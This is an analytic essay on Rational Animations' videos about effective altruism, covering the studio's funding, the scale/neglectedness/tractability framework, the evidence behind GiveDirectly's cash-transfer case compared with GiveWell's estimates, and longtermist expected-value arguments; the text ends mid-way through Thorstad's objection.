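# Rational Animations' introductions to effective altruism and cause prioritization

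## The channel and how effective altruism compares causes

Rational Animations is a nonprofit studio with a YouTube channel of the same name. It makes animated videos about clear thinking, doing good and, especially in recent years, the dangers of artificial intelligence. A few of the videos introduce parts of effective altruism. *What is effective altruism?*, the movement's introductory essay, defines it as "a project that aims to find the best ways to help others" and to act on what it finds. Effective altruism is partly a research field and partly a community of people who give money or choose careers based on that research.

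Effective altruism rests on the empirical claim that some charities help 100 or even 1,000 times as many people as others with the same resources. If that is right, a donor does far more good by choosing well than by giving a little extra, and the biggest choice is which problem to work on. Comparing problems, such as extreme poverty and the risk of a catastrophe from AI, is called cause prioritization.

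### The studio and its money

A scriptwriter who posts online as "Writer" started the channel in February 2021 with their girlfriend, an animator. In *Introducing Rational Animations*, Writer set out a long-term mission of making "high-quality animated videos about rationality and Effective Altruism", spreading those ideas to a wider audience and organizing fundraisers. At first Writer narrated the videos and did everything else except the animation and graphics. Writer described the first three animated videos, on Bitcoin, the halo effect and why people finish their projects late, as trials.

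Rational Animations is a US 501(c)(3) charity and has been tax-exempt since October 2024. In a later post seeking new board members, Emanuele Ascani, who founded the studio with Michela Biancini, said the channel had 450,000 subscribers and 32 million views. Ascani, Biancini and a third employee, Kristy Steffens, were the only board members. Ascani and Biancini are also a couple, which Ascani called "not ideal". The studio wanted at least two directors from outside the staff who could vote on salaries and strategy without a conflict of interest.

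Rational Animations' first known grant came in April 2021 from the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund. Writer spent it on equipment for the animator, six months of salary and a new narrator, and also considered paying for advertising. Larger sums followed from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grantmaker inspired by effective altruism. It recommended two grants totaling $285,000 in 2021 and another $1,000,000 in May 2023.

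The 2024 grant has two published figures, both covering two years. An Open Philanthropy notice lists €2,740,000 (about $2,980,355). *Rational Animations* (2024), a page from Good Ventures, the foundation that funds much of what Open Philanthropy recommends, lists €1,370,000 (about $1,495,355) and includes a note that the amount changed in January 2025. The second euro figure is exactly half the first, so these are almost certainly the same grant before and after a cut. Using the revised figure, Open Philanthropy's total support is about $2.78 million.

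The stated purpose hardly changed over those years. The money was for the animation costs of "YouTube videos about AI and AI risk", with rationality, effective altruism and transformative technology as further topics. In 2021 Open Philanthropy had asked for outreach projects that would enlarge "the community of people motivated to reduce global catastrophic risks". This doesn't prove that the funder shaped any particular script, but it does mean that AI risk was part of what the funder was paying for well before it dominated the channel, and that a video about global poverty was somewhat peripheral to the funder's purpose.

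### The four videos

Four of the channel's videos bear directly on where help does most good.

- The first appeared in 2021 and introduces longtermism, the view that people today should count the long-term future among their main moral priorities. Its script draws on a paper by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill and on an older one by Nick Bostrom. The narrator is Robert Miles, who makes his own videos about AI safety.
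- The second argues that this century may be the most important in history because of AI. Barnett (2022), in *The most important century*, posted the script on July 24, 2022. It adapts a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy. Matthew Barnett wrote most of it, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra contributed several paragraphs, and Karnofsky reviewed the result, according to Rational Animations.
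- *Can we make the future a million years from now go better?* followed later in 2022, for the launch of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. The Forethought Foundation had approached the studio about a video and arranged an early look at the book, as Rational Animations acknowledged when posting the script.
- The fourth, from 2023, makes the case for ending extreme poverty by giving poor people cash. Liu and Writer posted the script, which Allen Liu wrote with a good deal of help from GiveDirectly, a charity that hands out such cash and for which the video raises money.

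Three of the four had help from the people whose argument or charity they present. Getting their help is a sensible way to get the details right, but it is unlikely to reveal flaws in the argument.

None of the four seems to teach the method effective altruists use to choose between problems, which is to compare their scale, neglectedness and tractability. No other video on the channel appears to teach these factors by name. Writer has more recently posted videos on AI "sleeper agents", misaligned AI personas and when AI will automate all mental work. *What if AI just keeps getting smarter?* came out of a partnership with ControlAI, which campaigns about the risk of extinction from AI, and Rational Animations' *AI could be a tool for global control* (2025) surveys AI misuse and accidents. Writer also decided in 2021 to mention the effective altruism movement as little as possible, which may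 partly explain the apparent omission.

The factors still appear in the scripts, but separately. Liu gives the number of people in extreme poverty and notes how little government aid reaches anyone as cash. The 2022 longtermism script uses the phrase "unusually tractable" for our chances of influencing the far future. The 2021 video comes closest to a real comparison. It ranks preventing human extinction above speeding up technology, but only by the size of the stakes, without considering how much money and work each aim already attracts.

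### Three factors and a formula

Coefficient Giving, the studio's main funder, created the first version of the missing method. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, then developed it with staff of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. 80,000 Hours gives a popular version in *How to choose which world problem to focus on* and the exact version in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. The definitions are these.

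- **Scale** is how much good it would do to solve the problem.
- **Neglectedness** is how few resources already go toward it.
- **Tractability**, which 80,000 Hours calls solvability, is the share of the problem that people would solve if they doubled the resources.

*What is effective altruism?* applies the first two to pandemics. Terrorism killed about 500,000 people in 50 years, while COVID-19 alone killed over 21 million. Yet the United States spent around $280 billion a year on counterterrorism over a decade, compared with roughly $8 billion a year on preventing pandemics. Effective altruists look for large problems like this that receive relatively little funding.

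To get from a checklist to a formula, 80,000 Hours writes each factor as a ratio. *Against neglectedness*, a critical essay on the framework, and *Formalizing the cause prioritization framework* both spell the terms out:

> good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The first ratio is scale, the second tractability and the third neglectedness. Multiplying them cancels "% of problem solved" and "% increase in resources", since each appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator. This leaves the good done per extra dollar, which is what a donor wants to know.

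An example with invented numbers shows how the factors interact. A donor has $1 million to add to the funding for problem A or problem B. Solving A would be worth 1,000 units of good, and A receives $10 million a year. Solving B would be worth 10,000 units, and B receives $1 billion a year. For both, each 1% rise in resources solves another 0.1% of the problem.

| | Good per 1% solved | % solved per 1% more resources | Rise in resources from $1 million | Good done |
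|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 10 units | 0.1 | 10% | 10 units |
| Problem B | 100 units | 0.1 | 0.1% | 1 unit |

B is ten times as important, but A is a hundred times as neglected, so the same million does ten times as much good in A. B would have to be ten times as tractable to match A, with each 1% rise in resources solving 1% of the problem.

A's advantage also shrinks as its budget grows. The formula accounts for diminishing returns, the idea that people take the best opportunities first and leave later donors with harder ones. 80,000 Hours thinks the most plausible curve is logarithmic, which means that every doubling of resources produces the same amount of progress. An extra dollar therefore achieves half as much when twice as much money is already there. On that curve, once A's budget passes $100 million, the next million does more good in B.

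In practice, people rarely have such exact numbers. 80,000 Hours instead scores each factor logarithmically, with every two points representing a tenfold difference, and adds the scores. Under its rubric, A would get 8 points for neglectedness and B would get 4, while B would score 2 points higher on scale. A would finish 2 points ahead, which matches the tenfold advantage in the example. But 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident in a ranking only when the gap is at least 4 points, or a hundredfold difference, and regards a gap of 3 or less as closer to a tie. Its scores also suggest that some problems are 10,000 times better to work on than others, but it doesn't believe the real differences are that large.

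The scores also depend on where an analyst draws the boundary of a problem. "Combating malaria" will look more pressing than "global health" because malaria is one of the most promising parts of global health. An analyst could therefore bias the comparison toward a favored problem by defining it narrowly and its rival broadly.

### Where the formula can mislead

*Against neglectedness* disputes the assumption that returns change smoothly as more work goes into a problem. Some problems, such as developing a vaccine, yield almost nothing until the last piece is in place. If a breakthrough takes a fixed amount of work, the last researcher's year is worth no more than the first one's, and it makes little difference how many people came before. Early groundwork can even raise the value of later work by revealing which opportunities are easy. The people already in a field also may not have taken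 the best opportunities. Of 76 British animal charities on a Wikipedia list, *Against neglectedness* counts 4 that seemed to focus on factory farming.

80,000 Hours acknowledges that returns can increase, particularly inside a single organization or when fewer than about 100 people work on an issue, but it holds that diminishing returns are the norm across broad areas. For all-or-nothing problems, it counts a 10% chance of solving the whole problem the same as a certain 10% reduction. If solving problem A meant developing a vaccine, the extra $1 million would buy a 1% chance of 1,000 units, which again counts as 10 units. The calculation still works, but someone has to know that the million buys a 1% chance and not a tenth or a hundredth of that, and for a breakthrough nobody has made, that figure is a matter of judgment.

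The same essay makes two objections to the algebra. The first is that if the middle terms cancel, they could be anything, including the number of dragons in Westeros. The second is that tractability is undefined for a problem with no resources, because any first dollar is an infinite percentage increase. This is a real defect, though it affects few actual causes. The first objection seems to me to be answered by the purpose of the exercise. Good done per dollar is hard to estimate in one go, so 80,000 Hours breaks it into parts that people can estimate separately, and arbitrary terms would not help with that. Whether the parts are in fact easier to estimate depends mostly on tractability, which 80,000 Hours itself considers the hardest of the three to score.

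*Effective Altruism*, an essay on the blog Thing of Things, traces much of the political disagreement between effective altruists and the left to neglectedness. People who think that only mass movements change anything see a cause's many supporters as a reason to join, while to effective altruists those numbers suggest that others are already handling the problem. The formula can't settle this disagreement because it is built on the effective altruist's view of neglectedness.

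Another option is to compare projects directly instead of causes. Climate change attracted about $600 billion in 2020, so it looks crowded as a cause, but particular programs within it can still be short of money. 80,000 Hours agrees that direct comparison is sensible where good data exist and the projects share a common outcome. Health economists routinely compare projects this way, using quality-adjusted life years (a year of life, weighted by how healthy it is) per dollar. But 80,000 Hours says such data are often missing, above all for political advocacy, original research and fields where nobody has yet tested a way of helping.

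Unlike cash transfers, efforts to prevent human extinction are not well studied. To compare such different kinds of good, 80,000 Hours uses a rubric that scores them for scale. Eliminating extreme poverty gets 14 points, the same as reducing the risk of extinction by 1%. Eliminating the risk of both nuclear war and pandemics gets 16, and the two extra points represent ten times the scale. 80,000 Hours calls these trade-offs "extremely uncertain", says they depend on how much weight a person gives to future generations, and invites readers with other values to use a different definition of scale.

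## Cost-effectiveness and the case for cash transfers

The channel's video on cash transfers, *How to Eradicate Global Extreme Poverty*, draws on large randomized trials, and its case that money helps poor people is well supported. The evidence is much weaker for its claim that the cost of ending extreme poverty this way would fall every year. The video also does not compare the cost-effectiveness of cash (the good done per dollar) with that of other aid, which matters to anyone deciding where to give.

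### The plan in the video

Liu and Writer start from the World Bank's international poverty line, which in September 2022 was $2.15 per person per day in 2017 dollars, adjusted for price differences between countries. In 2017, 83 cents a day bought enough food to avoid starvation, but a fully nutritious diet cost $3.54, more than the poverty line itself. At the end of 2022, up to 685 million people lived below the line.

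Topping up each of those people to exactly the line would take about $100 billion a year, according to the Brookings Institution. This sum, which economists call the poverty gap, is only about 40 cents per person per day, but no real program could be that exact. About 10% of what GiveDirectly raises never reaches recipients, and corruption would take a further share. Most of the extra cost comes from targeting. Checking people's incomes is expensive and misses some of the poorest, and World Bank researchers found that in very poor places, paying nearly everyone can be cheaper and more effective. The plan would therefore also pay many people just above the line. GiveDirectly roughly estimates that the first year would cost $200 to $300 billion.

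According to the script, that is less than one 500th of a $160 trillion world economy and about 1% of rich governments' $27 trillion budgets. But the script is wrong to describe the sum as not that large an increase over existing aid. Governments gave $201 billion in official development assistance in 2022, so if they paid for the plan on top of that, aid would at least roughly double. These figures predate the 2025 aid cuts, to which GiveWell, a nonprofit that looks for the most cost-effective charities, responded with nearly $50 million in grants.

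Of the three factors for comparing causes, the figure of 685 million people addresses scale, and the trials and mobile payments support tractability. For neglectedness, the script cites GiveDirectly's estimate that less than 5% of official aid reaches people as cash, which would be under about $10 billion a year. This shows that cash transfers are neglected as a method, but the problem they address already receives a fair amount of attention and funding. The 5% figure is better evidence that governments should give more of their existing aid as cash.

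### The Kenyan trial

Much of the video's economics comes from *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022), which reports a trial in 653 villages in rural western Kenya. GiveDirectly sent about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 households. Households qualified if they had a thatched roof, a simple test of poverty that about a third of them met.

The researchers randomized twice so they could also measure effects on neighbors. They randomly assigned clusters of villages to a high or low group, then randomly chose two-thirds of the villages in the high clusters and one-third in the low ones to receive cash. This let them compare people who received nothing but lived near a lot of new money with people who lived near little of it.

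About 18 months after the transfers began, both recipients and non-recipients were spending 13% more per year than they otherwise would have. Business revenue rose by 65% in villages that received cash and by 48% in those that didn't. Recipients did not work less or spend noticeably more on alcohol, tobacco or gambling. Average prices rose by 0.1%, and no product's price rose by more than 1.2%.

Egger and colleagues estimate a multiplier of 2.5, meaning that each dollar sent from outside added about $2.50 to the local economy over roughly two and a half years. The mechanism is ordinary shopping. Recipients spent most of each dollar, largely on local goods and services, so about 76 cents became income for somebody nearby. If that person also spends 76% locally, and so does the next, the total is

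> 0.76 + 0.76² + 0.76³ + … = 0.76 ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 3.2

This textbook calculation gives a somewhat higher figure than the researchers measured. They suspect that output could grow without much inflation because local businesses had time to spare. The average non-farm business had 1.9 customers an hour, and a mill owner with nothing to grind can serve more people without buying a second mill.

Paul Niehaus, who co-wrote the paper, also co-founded GiveDirectly and chaired its board, so there was reason for an outside check. The findings held up under a reanalysis that GiveWell commissioned. GiveWell's *Re-evaluating the Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers* (2024) still has doubts about how precise the estimate is and how well it applies elsewhere. The data rule out a multiplier of 1 or less, which would mean no spillovers, at the 10% significance level but not at the usual 5%. Four other studies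 of GiveDirectly's program found no spillovers or slightly negative ones. The study area is also densely populated, with 393 people per square kilometer against a Kenyan average of 88, and a main road runs through it. Sellers in remoter places may be more likely to raise their prices. GiveWell's best guess is that neighbors gain 60% to 70% as much as recipients, while the Kenyan result alone would imply about 180%.

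### Whether the cost would fall every year

Liu and Writer infer from the multiplier that the first-year cost "will decrease every year thereafter" as whole economies grow. The animation shows a stack of dollar bills halving each year. The predicted decline matters a great deal because rich countries might accept a large cost that shrinks, but not one that stays the same forever.

An economics student objected on the Effective Altruism Forum that the Kenyan study doesn't show this. The multiplier measures how much economic activity one injection of money generates. Idle millers get work while their customers have cash to spend, but they may be idle again once it runs out. A lasting effect would be more plausible if businesses had expanded during the boom, but Egger and colleagues found little new investment and no sign of new firms. Most of the neighbors' gains also went to households too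 well off to qualify for a transfer, which limits how much those gains would reduce next year's bill.

The video's other evidence on lasting effects comes from Uganda. In 2008 the government offered grants to young adults who applied in groups with a written plan to train and start a trade. A lottery selected 265 of 535 eligible groups to receive the money, which averaged $382 per person, and nobody checked how they spent it. The table shows how much more recipients earned per month than the control group, converted from the shilling figures in *The (very) long-run impacts of cash grants during a crisis* (Fiala, Rose and colleagues, 2023).

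| Years after the grant | Everyone | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $8.40 | $11.20 | $3.00 |
| 4 | $10.60 | $10.40 | $10.80 |
| 9 | $2.40 | $1.50 | $4.10 |
| 12 | $7.00 | $9.80 | $2.10 |

After four years the grants had raised earnings by 38%. *The Long-Term Impacts of Grants on Poverty* (Blattman, Fiala and Martinez, 2020) reports that this gain had disappeared by year nine, mainly because people without grants had found other ways to earn more. The 12-year survey, conducted during the COVID-19 lockdowns in 2020, found that recipients' incomes were 22% higher than those of people without grants. But the p-value was 0.08, meaning chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 8% of the time. Fiala and colleagues could not rule out that the true effects at 9 and 12 years were the same, so the apparent recovery may be partly noise. It was also confined to men, and recipients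 were no better fed. *Timing matters* (Fiala, Rose and colleagues, 2025) kept the finding for men only and cautioned that it might not be definitive.

The script reports the disappointing nine-year results but still calls the effects "quite persistent", and it omits that women saw no benefit at 12 years. The student added that researchers who survey the same people repeatedly are more likely to find an effect by chance. No one can tell how much of the early success came from the cash and how much from making people plan a business.

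The best reply came from someone with almost 30 years of field work in rural Africa, who said the student had ignored what households buy, such as cement floors, metal roofs and irrigation pumps. Even a floor that earns no money makes a family better off for years, and in places where people produce a third to a half of what they consume, that counts as a real rise in living standards. The field worker calculated that if a quarter of each transfer went on goods that last three years, a $100 billion need would fall to $75 billion the next year and $56 billion the year after. The student largely accepted this, and their remaining complaint was that GiveDirectly hadn't made the argument itself.

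The reply's numbers are worth carrying further, because goods that last three years then have to be replaced. Suppose the need would be 100 a year without any help, and a quarter of each year's transfer buys assets that help for the next three years. Then

> this year's transfer = 100 − r × ¼ × (the last three years' transfers added together)

Here r is how much a dollar of assets reduces the need in each of those years. A generous assumption is r = 1, which makes a $100 roof worth $100 a year for three years. A more cautious one is r = ⅓, which makes the roof worth $100 in total by the time it wears out, just equal to its price.

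| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost falls by a quarter every year | 100 | 75 | 56 | 42 | 32 | 24 | 0 |
| r = 1 | 100 | 75 | 56 | 42 | 57 | 61 | 57 |
| r = ⅓ | 100 | 92 | 84 | 77 | 79 | 80 | 80 |

With r = 1, the field worker's pattern holds exactly for four years. In year five the first roofs wear out, and the cost rises again. It settles at 100 ÷ (1 + 0.75r), which is about 57 with the generous assumption and 80 with the cautious one. Applied to the video's $200 to $300 billion, that is about $114 to $171 billion or $160 to $240 billion every year, indefinitely. Ordinary economic growth could reduce the cost further, but the cash itself could bring it close to zero only if it bought things that keep producing income, such as a shop that earns enough to replace its own stock.

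GiveDirectly reports that recipients in the Kenyan trial and their neighbors were still spending more up to seven years later, though the results are unpublished. GiveWell has seen data showing that the effects had barely faded after five to seven years, but gives the data little weight for now because they haven't been peer reviewed and conflict with most other long-run studies. In *Long-Run Enterprise Responses to Redistribution* (2023), Egger, Haushofer and colleagues found early signs of lasting effects on the number and size of businesses in areas that got more cash, the kind of change the 2022 paper did not find. If these results hold up, the video's claim will be much better supported than it was when Liu wrote it.

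### Effective and most effective

The video argues that cash transfers do a lot of good for what they cost. It doesn't address whether another use of the same money would do more, which is the question effective altruists usually start with. GiveWell has compared other programs with cash transfers for years, and around the time of the video it rated the best opportunities it could find as ten or more times as cost-effective as cash.

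The gap has since narrowed because GiveWell raised its estimate for cash. In 2024 it concluded that GiveDirectly's main program was 3 to 4 times as cost-effective as it had thought, ranging from 2.6 times in Kenya to 3.8 in Malawi. The biggest reason was spillover benefits to neighbors. GiveWell also now thinks that the transfers prevent some child deaths, and that recipients outside Kenya are poorer and gains fade more slowly than it had assumed.

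Even so, GiveWell's *GiveDirectly’s Cash for Poverty Relief Program* (2024) rates cash as only 30% to 40% as cost-effective as the next grant GiveWell would otherwise make. In 2025, GiveWell generally looked for grants at least 8 times as cost-effective as its benchmark, and estimated that the money it gave averaged 16 times. Under GiveWell's 2024 definition, that benchmark is its old estimate for cash in Kenya. Relative to GiveWell's current estimate for cash, the 2025 bar is about 2 to 2.7 times and the average grant about 4 to 5 times.

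GiveWell's four top charities provide mosquito nets, malaria medicine, vitamin A and small payments to families who vaccinate their infants. They mostly save young children's lives, and cash may do that too. For *Can Cash Transfers Save Lives?*, Walker, Shankar and colleagues (2025) collected data on more than 100,000 births in the Kenyan trial area and found that the transfers led to 45% fewer deaths before age five. GiveWell halved an early estimate of this effect, partly because nobody understood how the transfers prevented deaths. In a 2026 version of the paper, Walker, Shankar and colleagues report that women worked 51% less in the three months before and after a birth and that children were better nourished, which helps explain the fall in deaths. They also found that mortality largely returned to its old level once the transfers ended.

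Even if cash transfers cut deaths among children under five by the full 46%, they would not be a cheap way to save lives. GiveWell calculates that $1 million, at about $1,200 per household including overheads, would reach 833 households with about 466 children under five. About 23 of those children would otherwise die, and the transfers would save about 10 of them, at roughly $100,000 each. GiveWell's top charities save a life for $3,000 to $5,500. Cash is less targeted because it goes to whole households, while malaria medicine goes to the children most at risk.

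Saving lives is only a small part of the benefit of cash transfers, though. In GiveWell's figures for Rwanda, prevented child deaths make up 8% of the benefit, while recipients' own higher consumption makes up about half and gains to neighbors a third. The overall ranking therefore depends on how GiveWell weighs extra income against lives. It bases those weights on surveys of donors, staff and people in Kenya and Ghana, and accepts that people can reasonably disagree about them. It has also begun to fund some income programs that would meet its usual standard only for a donor who values income gains twice as highly. GiveDirectly argues that the preferences of the people receiving help should count most, and that those people generally prefer cash.

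People who receive cash may not buy a net even if it is worth much more than it costs, partly because a net also protects the neighbors, by interrupting the spread of malaria, and mainly benefits small children, who don't control the money. Families also expect free nets every few years, and nets are cheaper when a charity hands them out to a whole region at once. These reasons explain how a sensible parent could spend the money on school fees and pass up a very good health purchase, but they don't show that GiveWell has the multiple right.

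New evidence could also change the ranking. GiveWell estimates that taking either the Kenyan spillovers or the unpublished follow-up at face value would raise cash to between 4 and 6 times the old benchmark. That is still below the 2025 bar of 8, though taking both at face value might be enough to reach it. GiveWell (2026) has also paid GiveDirectly to test variations on its transfers, hoping to find a more cost-effective version.

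Other critics doubt that aid is the right comparison. They point out that no country has ended extreme poverty through cash transfers, and that China did so mostly through economic growth after market reforms. GiveDirectly cites Rwanda as a counterexample, where the economy has grown by 5% to 10% a year for three decades but over half the population is still extremely poor. However, average income there is only about $2.60 a day, so the critics can fairly answer that Rwanda needs more growth.

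GiveDirectly's strongest argument applies to sums much larger than a viewer's donation. GiveWell directed $124 million to its top charities, which was 29% of a total of around $430 million. The video's plan would cost at least 450 times that total in its first year. Malaria affected only about a third of the extremely poor in 2021, and nobody could spend $200 billion a year on nets, whereas cash is useful almost everywhere. For a government with a huge aid budget, cash may well be among the best options. But on GiveWell's current estimates, a viewer's $100 would do at least twice as much good elsewhere.

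## Expected value and the long-term future

Malaria nets and cash help people who are alive now or soon will be. Rational Animations' two longtermism videos also count everyone who might ever live, which completely changes the ranking of causes. The 2021 script connects global poverty to the long-term future in a single remark, that no way of helping is certain to work, so donors should multiply even the benefit of malaria nets by the probability of success. The poverty video came out two years later, so the channel never used a comparison with poverty to introduce human extinction, and anyone who watched the videos in order heard about the galactic supercluster before the poverty video.

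### From 10²³ people to a priority

The 2021 argument extrapolates from centuries of progress in science and human well-being. If that progress continues, humanity might settle countless stars and produce trillions upon trillions of good lives, and what people do now could affect all of them. Writer takes this to support strong longtermism, which *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2019) defines as the claim that in many decisions the best option "ex ante" is the one with the best effects on the very long-run future. "Ex ante" means judged on what the chooser can know beforehand. Writer's simplified definition omits this qualification, which makes the view sound as if it required foresight. Thornley's *Summary* of the paper for Oxford's Global Priorities Institute separates the thesis about which actions have the best results from the one about what people ought to do.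 A viewer could accept the first and still think they owe more to people alive today.

The numbers come from Bostrom (2003), whose paper *Astronomical Waste* counts the people that the Virgo supercluster, our own group of galaxy clusters, could support:

> 10¹³ stars × 10¹⁰ people per star = 10²³ people

If each of them lives for a century, every century of delay in settling those stars means 10²³ fewer lives. A century has about 3.2 billion seconds, so each second of delay means about 32 trillion fewer. Bostrom's current text gives "over ten trillion", while Writer's script gives 100 trillion. The French translation, *Gâchis Astronomique*, also gives 100 trillion, which suggests that Writer followed an earlier version and did not misread the paper. Bostrom says the exact numbers don't matter as long as they are huge. He also gives a far larger figure, about 10²⁹ lives a second, for people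 simulated on computers. Writer cut a similar passage from an early draft.

On these figures, hurrying technology along looks like the best thing anyone could do. The animation shows a rising line of value shifting to the left, with the gain as the area between the two positions. But a catastrophe that ended humanity would erase everything under the line. Bostrom estimates that cutting the risk of such a catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. Neither Bostrom nor Writer shows the working, so a puzzled reader reconstructed it:

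> 1% × 1 billion years = 10 million years

As the reader noted, this assumes that civilization lasts a billion years and reaches full size in far less than 10 million. Writer also reversed the comparison, equating a one-percentage-point cut in risk with *advancing* technology by 10 million years. Such an advance is possible only if space settlement would otherwise be at least that far off. The calculation is more useful as an exchange rate: bringing settlement forward by one year is worth as much as cutting the risk by one in a billion.

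Writer then introduces expected value. To find the expected loss from extinction, the script multiplies a 16% probability by the number of future people. It leaves out the chance that survivors might never settle the stars, but this hardly matters with numbers this large. Even if settlement has a one-in-a-million chance, 10²³ future people still means 10¹⁷ in expectation. Some people distrust the argument because, with large enough stakes, even the tiniest chance of securing them outweighs any ordinary good. Philosophers call acting on such chances fanaticism. The script mostly avoids this problem because a 16% risk is not tiny. But a donor needs to know how much their money would reduce that risk, and Writer gives no estimate.

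The argument may work without the supercluster. In *How many lives does the future hold*, Newberry expects at least 100 trillion future lives even if humanity stays on Earth. One commenter who had discussed longtermism with dozens of people said the gigantic numbers made some of them roll their eyes, and thought smaller numbers made the point just as well.

### What readers objected to

Writer mislabelled the script's only probability, calling 16% the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of the chance of human extinction. Ord's figure is a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe within a century, which includes an unrecoverable collapse or dystopia as well as extinction. In the University of Oxford's *We're All Playing Russian Roulette*, Ord describes the figure as the chance that "we don't get through the next hundred years", which many people would take to mean extinction. After readers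 pointed out the mistake, Writer added a correction to the video's description. In *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) has since judged that the risk from climate change is falling and that the risk of nuclear war has risen.

The label makes little difference to the argument, since a permanent collapse would also destroy most of the future's value. The missing time limit is more serious, because the one-in-six estimate covers only this century, and the value of surviving this century depends heavily on how dangerous later ones will be.

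Several readers disliked the passage on person-affecting views, according to which creating a happy person is not in itself a gain. Writer concludes that people with such views should care roughly equally about preventing catastrophe and speeding up technology, because both raise the chance that people alive today will live extremely long lives. One reader replied that this ignores how tractable and neglected each aim is. Another pointed out that extinction would kill 8 billion people, which is a much simpler reason to prevent it.

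Bostrom's paper also considers the case in which only people alive now count, which the script leaves out. If none of them will live to see the stars settled, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each on average. Bostrom calls this a disaster on roughly the scale of world poverty, hunger and disease. In this case, a viewer could compare existential risk with global health directly. With 8 billion people alive, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million of them in expectation. At $3,000 to $5,500 per life, GiveWell's top charities would need $240 to $440 billion to save that many, if they could find that many to save. The comparison is rough, partly because those charities mostly save small children, who have more than 40 years ahead of them. Still, cutting the risk by a full percentage point for, say, $50 billion would do more good than spending the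 same amount on malaria nets, even without counting future people.

Another reader objected to the phrase "lives lost" for people who never come to exist, and asked whether we should also mourn the lives lost to vasectomy. Bostrom's main argument assumes that value is lost whenever a worthwhile life could have existed but doesn't. This premise is controversial, and the word "lost" makes it easy to miss.

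The script also doesn't discuss ways to make the future better other than ensuring survival. In their 2019 draft, Greaves and MacAskill discuss speeding up progress, preventing extinction and, as a separate option, influencing which of several lasting states a surviving humanity ends up in. Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes outcomes that permanently curtail humanity's potential, so the script touches on the worst of those states, but it doesn't discuss the choice between a mediocre future and a very good one.

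### Whether anyone can aim at the far future

The most liked comment under the 2021 video said that the world is too chaotic for anyone to know whether an action will help or harm people a million years from now. Writer built the 2022 script around this objection and conceded that the future's vastness alone does not make it a priority, since people today must also be able to improve it predictably.

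The 2022 script also uses smaller numbers. Following MacAskill's book, it supposes that humanity lasts about a million years, as long as a typical mammal species, and says that future generations would then outnumber ours by a thousand to one. This ratio is an underestimate, because humans have existed for only roughly 300,000 years. If the population stayed at today's level and people lived for eighty years, the remaining 700,000 years would hold nearly 9,000 times as many people as are alive now.

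The first evidence is historical. Shakespeare wrote a sonnet to preserve a young man's memory, Thucydides wrote a history meant to last forever, and the American founders expected their constitution to endure. Benjamin Franklin's attempt is the easiest to measure. After a French mathematician jokingly suggested that he invest money for 500 years, Franklin set aside £1,000 each for Boston and Philadelphia in 1790, most of it due after 100 years and the rest after 200. By 1990, Boston's fund had grown to $5 million and Philadelphia's to $2.3 million.

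These people reached posterity, but nobody knows how many others tried and failed, because we mostly remember the successes. Even Franklin could not have predicted that one of his two equal gifts would become worth more than twice the other. Lasting effects are also not always good. The founders' constitution, for example, protected slavery for more than seventy years. Thucydides has had readers for about 2,400 years, the longest of the four, but that is only about a four-hundredth of a million years.

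Writer next argues that some actions are good in almost any future. The main example, from MacAskill, is replacing fossil fuels with clean energy. Pollution causes 3.6 million premature deaths a year. Clean energy would also help prevent technological stagnation, and coal left in the ground would help survivors of a collapse rebuild industry. Writer generalizes that people can be pretty sure an action is good if it turns out well in vastly more futures than it turns out badly.

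The rule is wrong by the standard of the 2021 video, because it counts good and bad futures without weighing how good or bad they are. Suppose an action does 1 unit of good in 99 futures out of 100 and 1,000 units of harm in the other one. It passes Writer's test easily, but its expected value is (99 − 1,000) ÷ 100, or about −9. Decarbonization probably still passes when futures are weighed, since it is hard to imagine it doing harm on that scale. But its best-documented benefits are cleaner air and a more stable climate for people in the near future, and those would justify it without longtermism. The coal argument applies only if a collapse leaves enough survivors to need the coal.

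*Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* makes a more general objection. It argues that when researchers can measure an intervention's effects accurately, those effects seem to fade within years or decades, so the benefits of reducing extinction risk will probably fade quickly too. I think extinction is the best answer to the viewer's objection, because it is permanent. If humanity dies out now, we know there will be no people in the year 1,000,000 without having to forecast anything else about it. Preventing deadly pandemics, which Writer mentions only briefly, would have been a stronger main example.

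The last argument is that people today are unusually well placed to influence the future. If the economy kept growing by 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would become 10⁸⁶ times larger. That figure is correct, and it amounts to ten million trillion times today's world output for every atom within reach, so growth must slow down at some point. Humanity is also more connected than ever before, and if people spread to other stars, messages between them will take years. Writer infers that civilization is in an unstable period in which small changes could decide where it settles, and quotes MacAskill's image of a ball rolling fast over rugged ground.

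The growth calculation shows that the present *era* is unusual, but that era could last for many centuries. Writer relies on the channel's earlier video about AI for the claim about this century. The ball also illustrates the viewer's objection. A small push matters a lot on rugged ground, but it is hard to tell which valley the ball will end up in. People may be able to recognize a cliff and push the ball away from it, which again makes preventing extinction the safest example.

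### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad grants most of the longtermists' assumptions, including that existential risk is high today and that future people matter equally. He then argues in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), and at greater length in *High risk, low reward*, that high risk can make reducing that risk less valuable.

Suppose each century of human life is worth v, and every century carries the same risk r of extinction, forever. Call the expected value of the future W. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − r. If it does, it gains v and then faces a future exactly like the one it faces now. So

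> W = (1 − r) × (v + W), which gives W = v(1 − r) ÷ r

If all of this century's risk were removed, humanity would be certain to get v + W. The gain is v, the value of a single century, whatever the level of risk. With Ord's estimate of a one-in-six risk, W is 5v, and removing this century's risk raises it to 6v.

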